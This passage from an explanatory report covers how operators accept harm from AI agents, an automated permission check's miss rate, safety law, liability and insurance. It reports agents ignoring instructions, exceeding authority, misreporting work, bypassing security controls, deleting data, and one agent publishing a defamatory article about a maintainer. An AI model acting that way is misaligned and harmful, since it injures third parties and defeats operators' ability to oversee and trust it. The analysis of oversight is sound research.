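Lemkin was not unusual in carrying on. In a study that Mittal and colleagues ran in July and August 2026, 73 participants gave 365 judgements of failures. In 187 of these, the participant had experienced that kind of failure. Participants with such experience rated the failure 0.6 points less serious on a five-point scale than those who found it plausible but had never met it, and they were 0.87 points more willing to delegate again.

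Mittal and colleagues connect this with a known pattern in which people making risky choices give more weight to a risk they read about than to one they learn from experience. But people who use agents most will also meet the most failures, and they may have been keener on agents from the start. Those who had experienced a failure may also have been thinking of a mild case. Developers who knew of incidents were more likely to approve actions without close review, so hearing about failures may not make people cautious.

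One participant threw away all of an agent's changes and redid the fix by hand, yet called the failure only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again. Afterwards, instead of relying on the agent's summary, this person always inspected the changes before accepting them.

Changing the agent's instructions was the most common long-term response, making up 36% of the measures participants proposed. People who had experienced a failure favoured new instructions or closer checking, while those who had only imagined one were more likely to suggest changing the agent's permissions. Instructions are quick to write and leave the agent as useful as before. But Lemkin had already given his agent eleven warnings, and agents ignoring explicit instructions accounted for 13% of the failures that Mittal and colleagues found on Reddit.

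Participants adapted their response somewhat to the type of failure. They tended to propose tighter permissions when an agent had exceeded its authority, and more checking when it had misreported its work. They were much less willing to delegate again after an agent bypassed a security control than after most other failures.

### Operators who stopped

These studies reveal little about people who gave up on agents, because Mittal and colleagues recruited frequent users, and Anthropic's logs of experienced users can include only people who kept using agents.

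A few sources offer hints about operators who stop using agents. Anthropic found that users who seemed to be novices at a task abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions with no code written, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else, but it didn't check whether they came back another day. Some operators probably leave without suffering dramatic harm. One Reddit user whom Mittal and colleagues paraphrase had to supervise most of the agent's actions, so the process took several times longer than doing the work alone. Others stop only for a while, as AI companies have done with some of their own models.

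Surveys that leave out people who quit could make agents look safer than they are. Suppose 1,000 operators start using an agent that causes serious harm in one session in 1,000, and everyone who suffers that harm quits. After 750 sessions, about 528 will have quit and 472 will remain. A survey of those 472 would find no serious harm in any of their 750 sessions.

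## How much harm operators accept

An operator who runs an agent she knows will sometimes do harm has accepted some level of harm, even if she has never put a number on it. Whether that level seems reasonable depends a great deal on what she compares it with. An agent that seems safe compared with one that nobody checks can seem too risky compared with one whose every action an expert reads.

### One miss rate, several comparisons

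When Anthropic introduced Claude Code's automated check in March 2026, it tested the check on 52 overeager actions that agents had actually attempted at the company. The check let through about nine of them (17%). In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission to overwrite the code's shared history.

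Anthropic wrote that whether 17% is acceptable depends on what you compare it with. The check is a big improvement over bypass mode, but arguably a regression from carefully approving every action by hand.

The freelance programmer who gets 50,000 approval prompts a year, five of them for harmful actions, can express these comparisons in dollars. Suppose each harmful action she misses costs her $5,000. Suppose also, generously, that she would catch 95% of harmful actions if she spent a full minute on every prompt.

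| What she does | Harm per year | Cost of her time |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass mode, no oversight | $25,000 | $0 |
| Approves prompts as Anthropic's hired testers did, at 10 seconds each | $21,600 | $11,100 |
| Uses the automated check | $4,250 | About $270, if each of its 200 false alarms takes her a minute |
| Reviews every prompt carefully | $1,250 | $66,700 |
| Doesn't run the agent | $0 | All the time the agent would have saved |

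With the automated check, she loses $4,250 a year to harmful actions. That is 83% less than in bypass mode, but more than three times as much as under careful review. To know which comparison matters, she has to predict what she would do without the check. The check makes her work more dangerous, though far cheaper, if she would otherwise spend 833 hours a year reading prompts, but safer if by the second week she would stop reading them and just click "approve".

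Operators may be poor judges of this, and companies that sell agents can also choose the comparison. By August, when Anthropic made the check the default, it was asking whether the check was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". That standard is fair for a default setting, since most people who get it are average users. But it is much easier to meet than a standard of careful review, and a bank whose staff read every command would learn little from it.

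The programmer could also compare the agent with an employee, since people delete the wrong files too. If a temporary assistant would make two $5,000 mistakes a year on the same work, the agent's $4,250 looks good. But she should also count the cost of supervising each of them. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind point out in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that an agent doing high-consequence work may need so much monitoring that a person would be cheaper.

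A lower miss rate doesn't guarantee less harm over a year either. If the check lets the programmer run her agent five times as much, the agent will attempt 25 harmful actions instead of five, and about 4.25 will get through. When she approved prompts as badly as the testers, about 4.3 of the five got through. She would get five times as much work done with about the same harm, which may be worthwhile even though she would be no safer.

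### How firm the 17% is

With only 52 actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. At 30%, the programmer would lose $7,500 a year instead of $4,250.

The 52 actions also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Harmful actions that nobody noticed are missing, and the check may be better or worse at catching those. We can't use the set to measure how well careful people do either, since some of the actions are in it because a person caught them.

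Anthropic could have had a lower miss rate, but with more false alarms. Its check uses a quick filter that looks at each action and a slower stage that reconsiders whatever the filter flags. On its own, the filter missed 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. Adding the slower stage cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%.

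Using the filter alone, which is the stricter setting, would give the programmer about 4,050 more false alarms a year and about one fewer harmful action every two years. If each false alarm took her a minute, the extra alarms would cost her $5,400 a year, so she should prefer this setting only if a harmful action costs her more than about $10,400. That threshold would be lower if we counted the false alarms the agent can recover from without her, which it often can. The 17% figure partly reflects a decision about how much interruption users would tolerate.

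### The comparison of flagged sessions

The real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged were from May and June 2026, on accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session for harm, from 0 to 10, and for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Overwriting a scratch file counted as 0, deleting rows from a live database as 7, and leaking a company's entire source code as 10.

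Harm of level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those under the automated check. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions, 63 of which contained serious harm. If they also flagged 1,000 automatic sessions, 24 of those would contain serious harm, and the check would look much safer. If they flagged 3,000 automatic sessions instead, 72 would, and the check would look slightly worse. The check looks worse whenever the systems flag automatic sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones.

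We don't know whether they do. If the systems flag a session whenever an agent attempts something harmful, the check would have blocked the attempt in many of the flagged automatic sessions, and the lower share would be a sign that the check works. But if the systems tend to flag long unattended runs, they would flag many harmless automatic sessions, which would lower the share without making anyone safer.

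The 2.4% is a share of flagged automatic sessions, not an operator's own chance of serious harm. If the systems flagged one automatic session in 100, they would catch serious harm in about one in 4,200 of all automatic sessions. A developer who runs 2,500 sessions a year would have one such session about every 20 months, plus any with serious harm that the systems failed to flag.

### Limits on severe and irreversible harm

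Some operators add rules that apply however good an agent's average results are. The simplest rules forbid certain actions altogether. Anthropic designed its check never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. To do that, a user must switch to another mode or run the command herself. Companies can also add their own forbidden actions. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the check hands decisions back to a person.

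A ban on irreversible actions, like a limit on access, spares an operator from estimating the probability of a disaster. But banning all of them would remove most of what makes an agent useful. Nobody can unsend an email, so a total ban would stop an agent from even emailing to confirm a dentist's appointment. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tighter limits on an agent's authority for irreversible tasks, such as making a trade or deleting a database, than for reversible ones, such as drafting an email.

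An operator can also set stricter limits for worse harms, as AI companies do for their own models. She might tolerate a $50 mistake every week, a $5,000 mistake every two years and a $5 million mistake once in 2,000 years. If she works 50 weeks a year, each of these costs her an average of $2,500 a year, so she is still following the expected-loss rule. If she tolerates the $5 million mistake only once in 10,000 years, she is giving severe harm five times as much weight. That may be sensible if such a loss would bankrupt her.

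She can't tell from watching the agent whether it will stay within such a limit, just as she can't rule out a rare data leak that way, so she has to restrict what the agent can access.

### "As low as reasonably practicable"

Where harm cannot be entirely prevented, British safety law requires employers to reduce the risk to a level that is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the standard, explains it in *ALARP "at a glance"*. The standard rests on a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, Edwards v. National Coal Board. The owner of a workplace must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant by comparison.

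ALARP is stricter than the expected-loss rule. Suppose the programmer already uses the automated check and could prevent another $1,000 of harm a year by spending $1,330 worth of time on her agent's riskiest requests. If she only compared costs with benefits, she would refuse, but ALARP would require her to do it because $1,330 isn't grossly more than $1,000. Carefully reviewing every prompt would cost her about $66,400 more than the automated check and prevent $3,000 more harm, a ratio of 22 to one, so she could probably refuse that.

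HSE says there is no simple formula for what ratio counts as gross, and that the disproportion can be greater when the risk is larger. In its examples, £1 million is obviously too much to spend on preventing five bruised knees, but not on preventing an explosion that could kill 150 people. The law covers health and safety, so it wouldn't protect the programmer's files, but she could apply the same reasoning. If her agent controlled the valves in a chemical plant, a ratio of 22 to one might not be enough to excuse her.

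Inspectors usually check whether an employer follows recognised good practice instead of comparing the risk with the sacrifice needed to reduce it. For a new technology there may be no recognised good practice, and HSE then expects employers to make that comparison directly. HSE also tells its staff not to treat a precaution as required just because a few employers have adopted it.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) accepts that harm will sometimes occur even where an employer has made a risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), because risk "can never be entirely eliminated unless the activity is stopped". An employer could therefore take every reasonable precaution with an agent and still face a risk too large to justify running it.

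### Acceptable risk in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a similar requirement for the AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include some systems used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, so the requirement could apply to an agent that screens job applicants but probably not to one that tidies its owner's inbox. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires a risk management system that covers the AI system's whole life. Both the risk remaining from each hazard and the overall remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable".

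The article gives no number for "acceptable", but it does set an order for dealing with risks. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, should first remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible. It should then add controls for the risks it can't remove, and give the organisations that use the system information and, where appropriate, training. Read literally, "technically feasible" could demand more than "reasonably practicable", since a measure can be feasible but ruinously expensive. But the article also refers to an appropriate balance between measures, and *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm Under the EU AI Act* proposes using ALARP to help interpret "acceptable".

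Article 9 also requires testing against measures and probability thresholds that the provider defined beforehand. A provider that complies can't pick a flattering comparison after seeing a disappointing result, but it can still choose a lenient threshold at the start.

These rules do not apply yet. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. An amendment in July postponed the first date from 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review.

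### Where people draw the line

Ordinary users seem to care about things that averages and legal standards don't capture well. In *Assistant or Actor*, the study of regret mentioned earlier, 20 computer science students used OpenClaw for five tasks on made-up documents and rated each from 1 to 5. One task was to write and send an email to a professor. Another, which the researchers considered higher-stakes, was to find the right version of an assignment and check that it was ready to submit.

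On average, the students rated their wish for the agent to ask before acting at 4.65 for the email and 2.40 for the assignment. The agent had already sent the email, but it had only identified the assignment file, which a student could still check before submitting anything. All 20 students commented that the agent had sent the email without asking, though most thought it was adequate or good. The researchers conclude that the students regretted unauthorised action more than poor work.

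But the task was to send the email, so it is debatable whether the agent did anything unauthorised. One student admitted telling it to send the message once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped so a person could review the text. The students seem to have wanted a final check before an irreversible action, even after permitting it, and an operator who judges her agent only by whether it obeyed would miss that.

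The email also had the lowest score for success, 3.70 compared with at least 4.30 for the other tasks, so its quality may have contributed to the discomfort. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, and this version of OpenClaw sent emails without showing them first. Eighteen of the 20 students thought the agent riskier than a chatbot, but none refused to use it in future. Nine would use it only for low-risk personal tasks.

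A larger survey found that people usually want to delegate part of a task. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults who had used AI about 45 everyday activities in nine areas of life. Each person judged one activity from each area. In 16% of the 2,601 judgements, the person wanted AI to do none of the activity, and in 15% all of it. People rejected AI most often for mental health and emotional support, where 32% wanted it to do nothing, and were most willing to hand over communication, where 25% wanted it to do everything.

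This seems to conflict with the students' reaction to the email. People may find it easier to delegate a message in a hypothetical scenario than to watch an agent send one in their name. The activities also differed, and some people in the survey did want to give final approval. One wanted the agent to find appointment times but ask before confirming any.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude from such answers that people want "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps the final say. Their evidence that people want the final say is weaker than this suggests. Only 8.8% of the usable written answers included an explicit request to review, approve or override what the AI did, although some people may have taken this for granted. The researchers also only asked people who wanted at least some AI involvement.

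People who trusted the agent more wanted it to do more. After adjusting for other factors, each extra point of trust on a five-point scale went with about half a point more delegation. Those who worried that life would become less fulfilling, a concern unrelated to accidents, wanted the agent to do less. After the same adjustment, neither concern about privacy nor an activity's effect on the well-being of people the respondent cared about made a clear difference.

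### People who never agreed to the risk

The survey didn't ask about strangers, so that last result may not extend to them. But it fits the objection that operators shouldn't decide how much harm is acceptable, because an operator can accept a risk to her own files but can't consent on behalf of someone else.

The payroll owner's agent can access the bank details of her clients' employees. She weighs the risk of a leak against the 10 hours a week she saves. The employees save nothing, so they would naturally compare the risk with having no agent at all, but they may never have heard of it. She could ask her clients for permission, and some might agree in return for a lower fee. They would then be accepting a risk on their employees' behalf, much as she had been doing.

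One reply is that people expose strangers to risk all the time. A driver can't ask every pedestrian for consent. But drivers don't set their own speed limits, and society tolerates the risk partly because pedestrians have some say in the rules and most of them benefit from cars and deliveries. The clients' employees might likewise benefit if the agent made fewer payroll errors than a tired person would, which would give them a reason to accept the agent but wouldn't show that they had accepted it.

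Under British safety law, an employer can decide that a precaution costs too much without the consent of everyone at risk, but may have to defend that decision to an inspector or a court. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which deals with major industrial accidents, notes that the general duty to reduce risk covers "employees, and others". The payroll owner doesn't have to defend her decision to anyone unless a contract or another law requires it, and the people whose details she holds may find out only after a leak how much risk she accepted.

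## Who pays when an agent does harm

An operator can profit from an agent that does more harm than good overall, because some of the harm falls on other people. Economists call this harm to others an external cost. The expected-loss rule leaves out any of it that the operator neither pays for nor cares about.

### The operator's share of the loss

Let T be the total loss to everyone, and s the share of it that the operator bears. She comes out ahead on average when

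G − C − O > s × p × T

The payroll owner gains $37,600 a year from her agent, before counting any harm it does. Suppose the agent has a 5% chance each year of causing a leak that does $2 million of damage, and she would bear 30% of that through repairs and compensation. Her expected loss is 0.3 × 0.05 × $2,000,000, or $30,000 a year, so she runs the agent and expects to be $7,600 better off. But the total expected loss is $100,000 a year. Her clients and their employees bear the other $70,000, so the expected result for everyone taken together is a loss of $62,400.

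She would switch the agent off if her share of the cost of harm rose above 37.6%. A lower share also weakens her incentive to take precautions. For example, she should spend $5,000 to prevent $10,000 of expected harm a year, but at a 30% share she would save only $3,000 and would probably refuse.

The sum leaves out what other people gain. If the agent saved her clients more than $62,400 a year through lower fees and fewer wage errors, it would be worth running overall, though an employee who lost their savings after a leak might disagree.

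Even when the law makes operators liable for all the harm they cause, the share they actually pay, s, can be below 100%. If victims trace only half of all leaks to their source and win full compensation in 60% of those cases, operators pay for 30% of the harm from leaks.

### Operators who can't pay

Even an operator who always gets caught may not have enough money to pay for the harm. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in a 1986 paper, *The Judgment Proof Problem*, whose title refers to people too poor to pay what a court orders. Someone with $600,000 loses $600,000 whether the damages are $600,000 or $60 million. Shavell showed that such people take too little care and do too much of the risky activity, because they don't pay for harm beyond what they own.

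Suppose the payroll firm is a limited company with $600,000 in assets, and creditors cannot take its owner's savings or house. Even if a court held the firm responsible for the whole $2 million, it could lose only $600,000, the same 30% share as before. A $20 million leak would cost it no more. The owner would therefore have no financial reason to keep extra records away from the agent, although doing so may be the cheapest way to protect the people in them.

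This partly reverses the earlier conclusion about ruin. An owner who could lose her house should demand better odds than the expected-loss rule requires, but one who can lose only her company may accept worse odds.

Agents make the problem more common, because someone with very little money can now run software that reaches thousands of strangers.

### Whom courts hold responsible

The best-known ruling concerns the chatbot on Air Canada's website. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked it about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket being issued. Another page on the site said they couldn't apply after travelling, and Air Canada refused a refund.

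In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. Rivers (2024) called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. He also saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

Rivers sits on a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. The legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the ruling "a low-level decision" and its analysis rather superficial. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them, so the case doesn't settle whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected it.

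Moffatt waited 15 months for the money. Most people would give up sooner over such a sum. If one misled passenger in 20 persisted, the airline would bear about 5% of the losses its chatbot caused, though it is legally responsible for all of them.

In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results, according to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026). The court rejected Google's arguments that users can check the answers themselves and that they generally know not to trust AI blindly. If other courts reason the same way, operators won't escape liability by arguing that everyone knows agents make mistakes.

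Neither case involved an agent that moved money or broke into a system. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's November survey of American law, explains how existing rules might apply to such an agent. The Restatement, an influential summary of the law of agency, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, so an operator can't blame it as she might blame an employee who acted on his own. In nearly every state, a contract that software accepts on her behalf can bind her even if no person reviewed it. Hacking laws are harder to apply because they generally require that someone acted knowingly or on purpose.

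In early October 2026, courts had mostly not yet dealt with harm by AI agents, according to *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?*, which The Indian Express republished from The New York Times. Two lawsuits against OpenAI may change that. A Californian nonprofit sued over a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Florida's attorney general is asking a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards that an outside group has approved.

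OpenAI built and ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so a ruling on that attack may not settle how to divide the loss when a payroll firm runs an agent it bought. A Senate bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would cover companies that build agents and companies that run them. Dickinson Wright reports that both could face civil and criminal liability if their agents hacked someone.

### The test for negligence

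A victim who cannot prove intent will usually have to show that the operator was careless. Lawyers at a discussion in Washington, reported in *Panel* (Keith, 2026), said that a negligence claim generally requires showing that the defendant owed the victim a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and thereby caused an injury the law recognises.

The American judge Learned Hand gave a formula for "reasonable" in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody on board. If B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the accident without it and L the resulting loss, the defendant is negligent for skipping the precaution when

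B < P × L

If the precaution would only reduce the risk, a court should compare its burden with the reduction in expected loss. Suppose the payroll owner could spend $10,000 a year in staff time to keep account numbers away from her agent, and that this would cut the chance of the $2 million leak from 5% to 1%. The precaution would prevent $80,000 of expected harm, so she would be negligent not to take it. Unlike the British safety standard described earlier, Hand's formula wouldn't require her to spend $1,330 to prevent $1,000 of harm.

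If she takes the precaution and the leak happens anyway, she owes nothing, and the remaining $20,000 a year of expected loss falls on other people. Her net gain is now $27,600, which is more than that loss, so the agent is still worth running overall. But if no affordable precaution would reduce the 5% risk, she could take the care the test requires, owe nothing, and keep running an agent that costs others far more than it earns her. A court could treat switching the agent off as the precaution, since she would give up only $37,600 to prevent $100,000 of expected harm. But courts usually consider how carefully someone did something, and less often whether they should have done it at all.

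The formula also needs a probability that the owner doesn't know. The law professor Ryan Calo warned of "victims without perpetrators" in The New York Times. He said negligence may be hard to prove when a model behaves harmfully for the first time, because the company may not have foreseen it.

An operator who distrusts her agent is more exposed to liability. If she wrote to a colleague in March that the agent might leak bank details, and it leaked them in June, her message is good evidence that she foresaw the harm. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat even unexpected behaviour by an AI system as foreseeable and as a sign of weak safeguards. Keeping her doubts out of writing or limiting her tests of the agent would be a bad defence, because a court can also hold her negligent for a risk she should have known about.

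Approval prompts make it harder to judge whether a firm took enough care. A firm whose staff approved every action could show a court a long record of human review. But Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so such a record might be weak evidence that the firm acted safely.

### What suppliers' terms disclaim

The operator may recover little of her losses from the company that supplied the agent. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), individual users are responsible for all actions the service takes on their behalf, and they accept that those actions may not work as intended. Anthropic provides the service "as is" and limits its total liability to the user's last six months of fees or $100, whichever is greater. A subscriber who pays $20 a month could recover at most $120. She also agrees to cover Anthropic's costs if someone else sues it over her use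 of the service. The terms note that some jurisdictions don't allow all of these limits.

They also tell users not to rely on any action without independently confirming its accuracy. Checking every action would take up much of the time the agent saves, and most users probably don't do it.

Business customers face a similar limit. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause from Anthropic's commercial agreement that generally caps each side's liability at the previous 12 months' fees and excludes liability for lost profits and lost data. If the payroll owner's supplier used the same clause, she could recover at most $2,400 of a $2 million loss.

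Other suppliers ask more of their customers. Meta's terms for business AI, in force from 30 October 2026, reportedly require customers to defend Meta against claims over their agents and compensate it for resulting losses. This comes from Under30CEO's *AI Liability*, which relies on secondhand reports and advises readers to check the contract.

These clauses raise the operator's share of the loss and lower the supplier's. The operator then has more reason to be careful, but the supplier has less reason to fix faults, which it could often do for every customer at once. The clauses don't bind people who never agreed to them, so an employee whose bank details leaked can still try to sue the supplier. The supplier could then demand the money from the payroll firm, which has only $600,000.

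### Software as a product in the EU

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, will soon limit what suppliers can disclaim. It counts software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer can't exclude this liability by contract.

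The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property, except property used only for work. It also covers the destruction or corruption of data that the victim doesn't use professionally. A father whose consumer agent deleted his children's photographs could therefore have a claim against the agent's maker, though he might have no loss to claim if he had a free backup.

The directive would do much less for the people in the payroll records. It covers destroyed data but not the mere exposure of private data, so they would probably have to rely on data protection law. The payroll firm couldn't claim under the directive either, because only individuals can. The directive also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so there may be no manufacturer to sue over some personal agents.

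Its main effect should be on suppliers. A company that may have to pay for deleted photographs has a reason to stop its agent from deleting files permanently by default. An operator who only uses the agent faces little new liability, but one who substantially modifies it and puts it back on the market may count as a manufacturer.

### Insurance and its exclusions

Insurance can make an operator more or less careful, depending on how the insurer sets the price. If the insurer knows about the payroll owner's agent and charges her for the full risk, her premium will be at least $100,000 a year, and she will switch the agent off. If the insurer charges every payroll firm $5,000, whether or not the firm uses agents, she can run hers without paying extra for the risk.

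She might not buy the first policy, for a reason Shavell also gave. Her limited company expects to lose only $30,000 a year without insurance, so a $100,000 premium would mostly pay for losses that others would otherwise bear. A government could require her to buy it. Keith reports that the Washington panel discussed compulsory insurance for catastrophic AI risks, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which governs insurance for American nuclear plants. That law also caps the industry's liability, so the public would still bear part of the loss from a large enough accident.

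Some insurers have been reducing their exposure to harm caused by AI. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American policies, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 for general liability policies that exclude harm from generative AI. Other insurers have started to sell cover for it. Armilla, a specialist firm working with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy in 2025 for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. So an operator may need a separate policy for her agent, and she may not find out until she makes a claim.

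When insurance excludes harm done by AI agents, a wealthy operator has to pay for that harm herself, which should make her more careful. If the operator is too poor to pay, the main effect of the exclusion is that victims get nothing.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts. In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun submitted a small change to speed up the code. Willison (2026) describes the account as clearly run by an AI agent. Shambaugh rejected the change because the project accepts contributions only from people. The agent replied with a link to an article it had posted accusing him of prejudice.

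Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had searched the internet for personal information about him to use in the article. The agent claimed that he had rejected the code because AI threatened his sense of his value. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, about a quarter of the people who commented on the dispute sided with the agent.

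The operator came forward anonymously a few days later and said they had set up the agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, looked for projects by itself, wrote code, and kept a blog so that the operator could follow its work without getting messages.

The operator supervised the agent with "five to ten word replies", according to the statement that Shambaugh quotes. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually told it to respond without asking them. The operator said they hadn't ordered the attack or read it before the agent published it. When the agent told them about the angry reaction, they replied only that it should act more professionally. The agent kept running for six days after the article appeared, and the operator never explained why.

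The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down if it was right and not to be an asshole. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the article without the operator's direction or approval, 20% that it wrote the article with one or both, and 5% that a person wrote it or prompted it by hand in a chat. His reasons for favoring the first explanation include 59 hours of continuous activity and long posts that appeared too quickly for a person to have researched them. But no outsider could verify the operator's account, and the operator had an obvious reason to play down their part.

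By that account, the operator ran the agent on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data from leaking. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. These measures protected the operator quite well but did not protect Shambaugh.

The operator remained anonymous, so they bore almost none of the harm. When an operator risks that little, curiosity is enough reason to run almost any agent. We don't know whether this operator distrusted the agent beforehand, but they had so little at stake that they didn't need to find out whether it was safe. Their apology was conditional: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

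The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* describes the harm to Shambaugh's privacy and says that press coverage of the story included quotations that an AI had invented and attributed to him. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its account became inactive.

### Whether liability and reputation are enough

Some people would reply that liability and reputation already make firms careful. This is quite plausible in the payroll example, because a leak would drive clients away as well as cost the owner compensation. At a 30% share she was only $7,600 ahead, so with a 5% chance of a leak, she would switch the agent off if a leak would also cost her more than $152,000 in future profit. A payroll firm could easily lose that much once clients heard that their employees' bank details were public.

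Companies have also responded quickly to bad publicity. Replit announced new safeguards within 72 hours of its agent deleting Jason Lemkin's database. In November 2026, lawyers told the trade publication Digiday that OpenAI's terms for a new business service could make companies give up legal claims unrelated to the service. OpenAI changed the terms within hours of Digiday's first enquiry, according to the publication's article *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns*. But the new terms still released OpenAI from claims arising from a customer's own business agent.

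Concern for reputation restrains a firm most when its customers know it and can leave. Lemkin was a well-known customer with a large audience. By contrast, a payroll clerk whose details leak may never learn which company's agent was responsible, and she can't take her business elsewhere because her employer chose the payroll firm. The operator of MJ Rathbun had no reputation to lose because they were anonymous.

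Even a firm with a lot to lose relies on employees to approve an agent's actions, and those employees usually pay for none of the damage. The firm could require closer review, but it would then have to give them time for it.

In surveys, many company leaders say they restrict agents to low-risk work. That caution is consistent with the counterclaim, but they would do the same if they cared only about their own files and money. Researchers could test whether liability matters by comparing firms before and after their insurers stop covering harm from AI. If it matters much, firms with enough assets to be worth suing should tighten their oversight when the coverage ends, and firms with few assets should change little.

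## Pressure from rivals and managers

The owner of a payroll firm may want a person to check every payment that her agent prepares. But a rival that skips those checks can charge less, and she may lose clients to it. An employee can face similar pressure from a manager who expects him to use agents whether or not he thinks they are ready.

### Two firms that would both prefer restraint

Suppose two payroll firms compete for the same clients. Each can use its agent with restraint, meaning a person checks every payment, or loosely, meaning no one does. The table shows their yearly profits in tens of thousands of dollars.

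| | Rival is restrained | Rival is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Owner is restrained | 10 each | Owner 4, rival 14 |
| Owner is loose | Owner 14, rival 4 | 7 each |

If only one of two rival firms is loose with its AI agents, its lower fees win clients from the other. If both are loose, neither wins clients this way, and the lower fees and extra mistakes leave both worse off than if both had been restrained.

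But the owner can't choose for her rival. If the rival restrains its agent, she makes 14 by using hers loosely and 10 by restraining it. If the rival uses its agent loosely, she makes 7 by doing the same and 4 by restraining hers. Loose use is better for her either way, and the same is true for the rival, so they end up with 7 each when they could have had 10. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even if neither firm trusts its agent.

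Now suppose loose use also costs a firm an average of k a year in losses of its own, such as compensation or fines. A loose firm with a restrained rival then earns 14 − k, which is less than the 10 it would earn from restraint if k is above 4. If the rival is also loose, the firm earns 7 − k, which is less than the 4 it would earn from restraint if k is above 3. So restraint is better whatever the rival does if k is above 4, or $40,000 a year. If k is between 3 and 4, each firm does best by doing the opposite of the other.

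Only losses the firm itself bears count towards the $40,000. If it bears 30% of the harm, its loose use would have to cause more than $133,000 of expected harm a year before restraint was always better.

The firms might also keep each other restrained if they compete for many years. The owner would gain 4 in the first year by giving up restraint, but if her rival then did the same for good, she would lose 3 in every later year. She does better to stay restrained if the chance that they will still be competing the following year is always at least four in seven. This works only if each firm can see what the other does, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a firm's staff read payments before approving them.

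A firm may act on a guess about its rivals. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, attributes some of the push for AI-written code to executives' fear of missing out. They hear that Spotify's best developers have not written a line of code for months, and they want similar gains. Fortune (2026) quotes the cybersecurity expert Olejnik as saying that "everybody is going to deploy AI", though he objects to using it only for speed.

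These guesses can be wrong. Nolan notes that large companies with old, complicated software may not get the gains that AI companies report. If the owner would make only 9, not 14, by being loose while her rival stayed restrained, her best choice would be to match her rival, and both firms could stay restrained as long as each expected the other to.

### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a harsher contest, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. When µ is large, capability matters more than risk-taking.

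A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The "enmity" e is 0 if the team doesn't care who succeeds and 1 if it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

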